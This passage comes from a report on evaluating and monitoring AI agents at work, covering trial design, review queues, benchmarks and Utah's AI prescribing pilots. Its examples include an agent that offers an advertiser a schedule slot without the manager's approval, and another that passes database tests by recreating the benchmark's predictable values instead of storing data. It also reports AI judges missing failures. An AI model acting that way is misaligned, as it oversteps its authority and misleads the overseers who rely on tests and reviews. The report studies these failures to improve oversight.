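√(weight × prediction error / cost) / gap

- The prediction error is the mean squared error in predicting the missing result from what is already known about the case, such as how many tests failed.
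- The cost is the price of the replay.
- The gap is how far the joint workflow's estimated advantage exceeds the minimum the organisation requires. A smaller gap takes more evidence to confirm.
- The weight moves more of the budget to whichever comparison, with the human or with the agent, is harder to settle.

Quadrupling the prediction error doubles the probability of a replay, while quadrupling the cost of a replay halves that probability.

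The analyst then randomly selects cases to replay using these probabilities, predicts the missing result for every case, and uses the replays to correct the predictions. If a replayed case had a 20% chance of selection, its correction counts five times because it also represents four similar cases that were not replayed. The joint workflow passes only if the lower confidence limits of both advantages exceed the required minimum.

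In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly concluded 77.1% of the time that the joint workflow beat both alternatives. A standard method that considers prediction error and cost but not the gap did so 65.1% of the time. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better (44.4% against 39.1%). An organisation therefore needs a pilot large enough to show whether one comparison is clearly harder.

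In a replay, a clinician redoes an audit without the agent. The organisation learns what the clinician would conclude and can time the work, but it doesn't learn how long cases would wait if clinicians did all of them by hand. To estimate waiting times, it needs one of the trial designs described earlier or a simulation that uses the times from the replays.

### Finding the step that failed

The methods so far judge an agent by its end results. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that end results hide where an agent failed, and propose scoring every step instead. Their tool turns the record of an agent's work into a graph showing which steps depend on which. An AI judge then scores each step from 1 to 5, using different criteria for planning, choosing a tool, filling in the tool's settings, running it and writing up the result. If a failing step depends on an earlier one that also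 failed, the tool traces the failure back to the earlier step.

Researchers tested AgentEval on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Experts had marked 195 of 987 steps as failing. AgentEval found 89% of these failures, compared with 41% for a check of the final output and 67% for the same AI judge without AgentEval's graph. It named the right original cause 72% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

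The comparison with the final check is one-sided, because that check covers only the last step and can detect an earlier failure only if that failure visibly spoils the result. Some failing steps may also do no harm, because the agent notices and recovers. Counting failing steps also overstates the number of separate faults, because 63% of the failures came from an earlier error.

The graph is more convincing as a tool for repairs. During a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, it showed that 23% of the customer-service agent's failures came from one fault that cut off part of the company's policy text. Fixing that fault lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points. The pilot also produced 23 warnings that an update had made an agent worse. The engineers judged 8 of them genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. All the main results come from one organisation and from agents built on Claude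 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, both now old.

End results and step scores suit different decisions. A manager deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how many cases end well and how many staff hours they take, because a customer gains nothing from a correct step in a failed case. An engineer needs step scores to decide what to fix. Step scores can also help identify where a person should approve the work before it continues, and they might be better than the agent's own confidence for choosing which cases to review. An organisation could test this by using the READY procedure to compare the two methods on the same cases.

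### What a simulated workplace can test

A reviewer who sees only the finished work will catch some errors too late. In one test, an agent acted as a television programming director and had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. In two of three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email.

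*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by a language model. The 100 tasks are technically easy but require the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest setting, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84.0% of tasks, but all three times on only 50.0%.

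This agent succeeded on 68.2% of single attempts. If every task had been equally likely to fail, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 32% of them. It actually did so on 50%, which shows that the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An organisation could run its own typical tasks several times to look for the same pattern, then send the unreliable kinds to a reviewer.

Barres and colleagues also found that agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of the checks on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. Letting the models reason for longer reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. These results support requiring approval before an agent sends a promise or confidential information to a customer. The READY study tested only review after the agent had finished. To evaluate approval during the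 work, an organisation has to rerun the agent under each policy, because every approval or refusal changes what the agent does next.

The benchmark also gives reason for caution about using a second AI model as the reviewer. Five models read records of the working days, without seeing the list of checks, and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed days. In all 30 readings of the two days with the unapproved offer, the models said the agent had done well.

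The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary offices. Professionals who took the agent's place without AI help also struggled, fully passing 6.2% of their working days, though they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed.

CoworkerBench also cannot measure the delay that approval causes. Each turn by the agent takes 30 seconds of simulated time, but a colleague's turn takes none, so an agent that asks the sales manager for permission can have the answer at once unless the task's script delays it. In a real office, the manager might be in meetings all afternoon with requests from several other agents waiting, and each new approval rule would lengthen that queue.

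## Testing and monitoring agents in working organisations

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. An AI agent can also send more cases to the next step, because it produces work quickly and somebody still has to check it.

Suppose a reviewer can handle 50 code changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 9.6 minutes, and receives 40. Utilisation is 0.8, and by the one-server formula a change waits 4 service times on average, or 38 minutes. The developers then start using an agent and submit 48 changes a day. Their output rises by 20%, but utilisation rises to 0.96 and the mean wait to 24 service times, or almost four hours.

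The reviewer now has almost no spare time. If the agent's changes took 10 minutes to review instead of 9.6, the reviewer could handle only 48 a day and the queue would keep growing. But if another tool cut review time by a fifth, the mean wait would be 25 minutes even with 48 changes a day, and the team would have more output and shorter waits than before.

Agents can also change when work arrives. A developer might start five agents at once and submit all their changes together. If the original 40 changes a day came in batches of five, the mean wait would rise from 4 service times to 14. Evaluators should therefore record when changes are submitted as well as how many.

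### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv is an online server where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the next took two. The submissions of September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 per 100 papers.

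In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and says AI tools are helping to drive the increase in submissions. Submission counts alone can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

In October submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have been higher without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that the cap failed. A cap of two removes only each person's third and later papers, so it has little effect on the total if most people submit one or two. A better test would be whether papers now wait less time for a moderator and generate fewer tickets.

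Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based its submission limit on how much time its volunteer moderators have, so the supply of moderators now determines how much science enters the record. The limit also moves some of the waiting to before submission, where arXiv can't measure it, because authors who have reached the limit must hold finished papers until the next month.

### Field evidence on AI at work

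Studies of generative AI often find large gains on single tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a review that found gains of 20–60% in randomised trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The field studies they mention cover customer service, writing, software and consulting. Most such studies measure tasks per hour or average handling time, so they could find a 20% gain even with the four-hour wait in the example above.

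#### Randomised trials of coding tools

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

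| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

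A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI reduces the total time by 32%, from 56 hours to 38. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the trial finds no effect.

Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. Both trials measured time per task, so their results can't show how long the changes waited for review or how often the changes failed later.

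#### Software delivery data

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked AI use to both higher throughput and greater instability, according to the essay *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. If agents overloaded reviewers, we would expect both more output and more failures. But this is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how often their software fails.

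A manager needs to know both how many changes a team makes and what share of them fail. If a team goes from 40 changes a day to 48 and the share that fail rises from 5% to 10%, working changes rise by 14%, from 38 to 43.2 a day, but failures more than double, from 2 to 4.8. Whether the team is better off depends on how long each failure takes to repair.

AI can improve whole workflows, as it did in the Houston stroke trial and the Swedish breast-screening trial. The AI did not clearly increase the workload at the next step in either trial, but an agent that submits as many changes as it can produce could do so.

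#### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. In August the bank reversed the decision, saying in a statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

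Commonwealth Bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that calls had risen and managers had turned to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. Both claims could be true if demand rose by more than 2,000 calls a week, or if the bank counted a call as avoided when the customer gave up on the bot and rang again later.

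Even if the bank's figure was right, it doesn't seem to justify 45 job cuts. If each call takes 10 minutes and each employee spends 30 hours a week on calls, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about 11 people. Calls would have to last about 40 minutes each to occupy 45. The bot probably also handles the simplest calls, which would leave staff with longer ones.

None of this establishes what effect the bot had. The figure of 2,000 is a company claim, and calls may have risen after the launch for other reasons. Information Age reports that the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from staff, so call volumes may not be the only reason for it. Before cutting jobs, the bank could have counted the calls that reached staff, including repeat calls within a week, and compared them with a forecast made before the launch.

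### Adapting trials to agents

#### When teams share a reviewer

Suppose half the developers in the opening example get the agent. They submit 24 changes a day, the other half submit 20, and all 44 go to the same reviewer. The mean wait rises from 4 service times to 7.3 for everybody. A comparison of the two groups would find no difference in waiting, even though the agent had almost doubled the wait for both. Doubling the increase to predict the wait if every developer had the agent would give 10.7 service times, less than half the actual 24.

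The organisation should randomise teams together with their reviewers. Agents can complicate this by changing code that belongs to several teams. Evaluators can use past records to find teams that often review each other's work, group them, and randomise the groups. If one security reviewer checks everything, no grouping will work. In that case, evaluators can instead measure how many changes each developer submits and how long a review takes, then use a simulation to predict how long changes would wait for review if every team used agents.

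Staff may also share tools across groups. Suppose an agent saves 20% of the time on any task, but people use it for 90% of the work in the AI group and 30% in the control group. The measured saving will be only 12%. Evaluators can get these rates of use from logs and divide 12% by the 60-point difference to recover the 20%. That correction works for time on a task but not for waiting time, because one person's use of the agent affects everyone in the queue.

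#### When people refuse to work without AI

A switchback turns the AI off for everyone in some periods, and METR's experience suggests that many developers would object. They might also save suitable tasks for the periods with AI. A practical alternative is to leave the agent on and vary the oversight policy between periods. For example, a person could review every change in some periods, and in others only the changes that the agent or a simple rule marks as risky. This can show how best to use the agent, though not whether it is worth having.

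Short periods are misleading because backlogs carry over from one period to the next. The reviewer needs two working days to clear 20 extra changes when 40 arrive each day, and ten days when 48 arrive. Instead of running longer periods, a busy team could borrow a second reviewer for a day at each switch to clear the backlog. Every period would then begin with an unusually short queue, so the team should measure review times and errors during the trial and calculate the long-run wait from those.

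#### When the model changes mid-trial

The simplest way to protect a trial of a few months against updates is to use the same version of the agent throughout, including its instructions and tools.

In a longer trial, an agent kept at a fixed version may be too outdated for anyone to buy by the end. The organisation can instead test a policy of continual updates, giving every site with AI each new version under a rule written in advance. The result then applies to that policy rather than to any one model. To measure the effect of a single update, the organisation can randomly choose half the teams with AI to receive it four weeks late. It should also log the version used for every case.

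#### When there are few comparable teams

If a company gives the agent to three of six teams, there are 20 ways to choose the three, so the smallest possible p-value for a benefit is 0.05. With four of eight teams, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is about 0.014. A company with fewer than about eight teams could agree with similar companies to run the same trial and pool the results.

METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks. That would reduce the problem of developers holding back tasks, but it would need more participants for the same precision, and more people might refuse to join. A company controls who gets a licence, so it can randomise the order in which teams get access, as the University of Wisconsin did with its note-taking software. That way, nobody has to give up a tool they already use.

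#### When one person supervises several agents

An evaluator can estimate how staff spend their time by asking them at random moments what they are working on. If 160 of 400 answers are "reviewing an agent's work", reviewing takes about 40% of their time, give or take 5 percentage points. Start and finish times overstate the work a task took if the person was doing something else in between.

Interviews also matter more in these trials. METR learned about the held-back tasks by asking developers, because a task that nobody submits does not appear in the data. Evaluators should ask such questions in the first weeks, while they can still change the trial's design.

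### Monitoring after launch

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that no test before launch can guarantee acceptable behaviour afterwards, because written requirements leave out things people want and test conditions differ from real ones. In one of their examples, the requirements for a database didn't say that it must store what its users put in. An agent asked to speed it up made it six times as fast and passed every correctness test by recreating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them.

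The paper proposes using evidence from live use to revise the requirements and the tests. It also warns that adding more AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all rely on the same incomplete requirements. The paper is an argument rather than a field study, but it gives a good reason to keep measuring agents once they are in use.

The table lists suggested measures for the team in the opening example. The limits are illustrative, and a team should set its own before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse poor results.

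| Measure | What to watch for | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unreviewed change | Work is arriving faster than staff can check it | One working day: agents stop submitting |
| Wait of the slowest tenth | A good average hides long delays | Four hours: fewer changes open at once |
| Review time | Reviewers are rushing | A fall of a quarter while the queue grows: recheck a random sample |
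| Rework within 30 days | Errors are passing review | 20 cases from one week's changes: review everything |
| Overrides, the share of the agent's work that reviewers refuse or substantially change | The agent has changed, or reviewers have stopped objecting | Half or double the usual share: recheck a random sample |
| Serious errors | A rare but costly failure | One: pause that kind of task |

The age of the oldest change still waiting is the best early warning of delays. The average time for finished changes leaves out those still waiting, so it can look good while difficult changes sit untouched. The one-server formula predicts that hardly any changes wait more than a working day when 40 arrive each day, but about 13% do when 48 arrive. The slowest tenth wait at least 100 minutes at 40 arrivals a day and at least about nine working hours at 48.

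Review time and overrides both fall when the agent improves, but they also fall when tired reviewers accept whatever it produces. To tell the difference, a second person can review a random 5% of accepted changes without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Rework also shows the difference, but only after the errors have done some harm.

Limits also have to allow for chance. If 5% of 240 changes a week normally lead to rework, the team should expect 12 cases a week. About once a year, it will see 20 or more in a week by chance. If the true rate doubles to 10%, it will see at least 20 in about five weeks out of six.

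Limiting the number of open changes is a milder response than a full pause. Suppose agents may have only ten changes open and always keep that many waiting or in review. By Little's law, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will finish each one an average of 96 minutes after submission. arXiv similarly allows three active submissions per person, according to Avasthi. In both cases, the remaining work waits before submission, so someone should decide which changes are worth making first.

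Fully pausing an agent works only if people can take over its work. An organisation that has already cut the staff who did that work may have to choose between a faulty agent and no service. Before cutting any jobs, an organisation can test whether its staff could take over by turning the agent off for a day.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe medicines, with physician review that loosens in stages. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's earlier pilot covers renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of that pilot.

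| Physician's role | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews prescriptions after issue | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Next 1,000 patients, every decision |
| Reviews a sample after issue | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The stages in Doctronic's plan are defined by numbers of patients, not by test results. The plan lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a case to a physician, but it sets no pass marks for them.

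#### Evidence for ending prior approval

The main question at this point is how often the AI would make a serious mistake if nobody checked first. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none in 250, the upper limit is 1.2%. Showing that serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 patients without one. Regulators could reasonably accept a higher limit for acne creams than for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

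Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If they agreed on 96 of the first 100 patients in the pilot, the true rate could be from 90% to 99%. The details of the four prescriptions they disagreed with also matter. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it, so for some patients the physician should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

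The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an update from about three months after launch, when physicians were still approving every renewal. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This evidence is useful, but physicians from outside the company should rate them too.

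#### Evidence for moving to samples

Reviewing every prescription after it is issued takes about as many physician hours as approving each one beforehand. Patients wait less, but physicians' workload falls only once they review just a sample. A wrong prescription can also reach a patient before anyone notices the error, so the state should know how long corrections take and how many patients used the medicine before the correction.

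This stage also needs enough time, because acne treatments often take weeks to work and side effects may take a while to appear. If 500 patients sign up quickly, the pilot could move to weekly samples before anyone knows how the first patients did. A better rule would require both a minimum number of patients and a minimum follow-up period for each.

Small random samples often miss rare errors. Suppose 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. Physicians should therefore also review every case with a warning sign, such as a new side effect or a pharmacist's query, and keep the random sample to look for problems that have no warning sign.

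#### Evidence of benefit

Doctronic plans to measure the time from a patient's request to the prescription renewal only in the last stage. The state office acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet and says most outcome measures will come later, once safety is clearer. Putting safety first makes sense, but recording times from the first day would take little extra work, since the system already logs its decisions. The state could then see how much delay prior approval adds. It would also need renewal times from ordinary clinics to show that patients get their medicine sooner with the AI.

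#### Whether to loosen review at all

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). News From The States reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing each renewal, but said it could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in staged designs like this one.

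That objection is strongest if review can only become looser. Permanent review of every case would keep the check but save physicians little time. A compromise is to let the pilot return to an earlier stage, so that one serious error or a fall in agreement brings back prior approval. A major update should also bring it back. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes into the AI's training, so the system that reaches the last stage may not be the one that physicians checked in the first.
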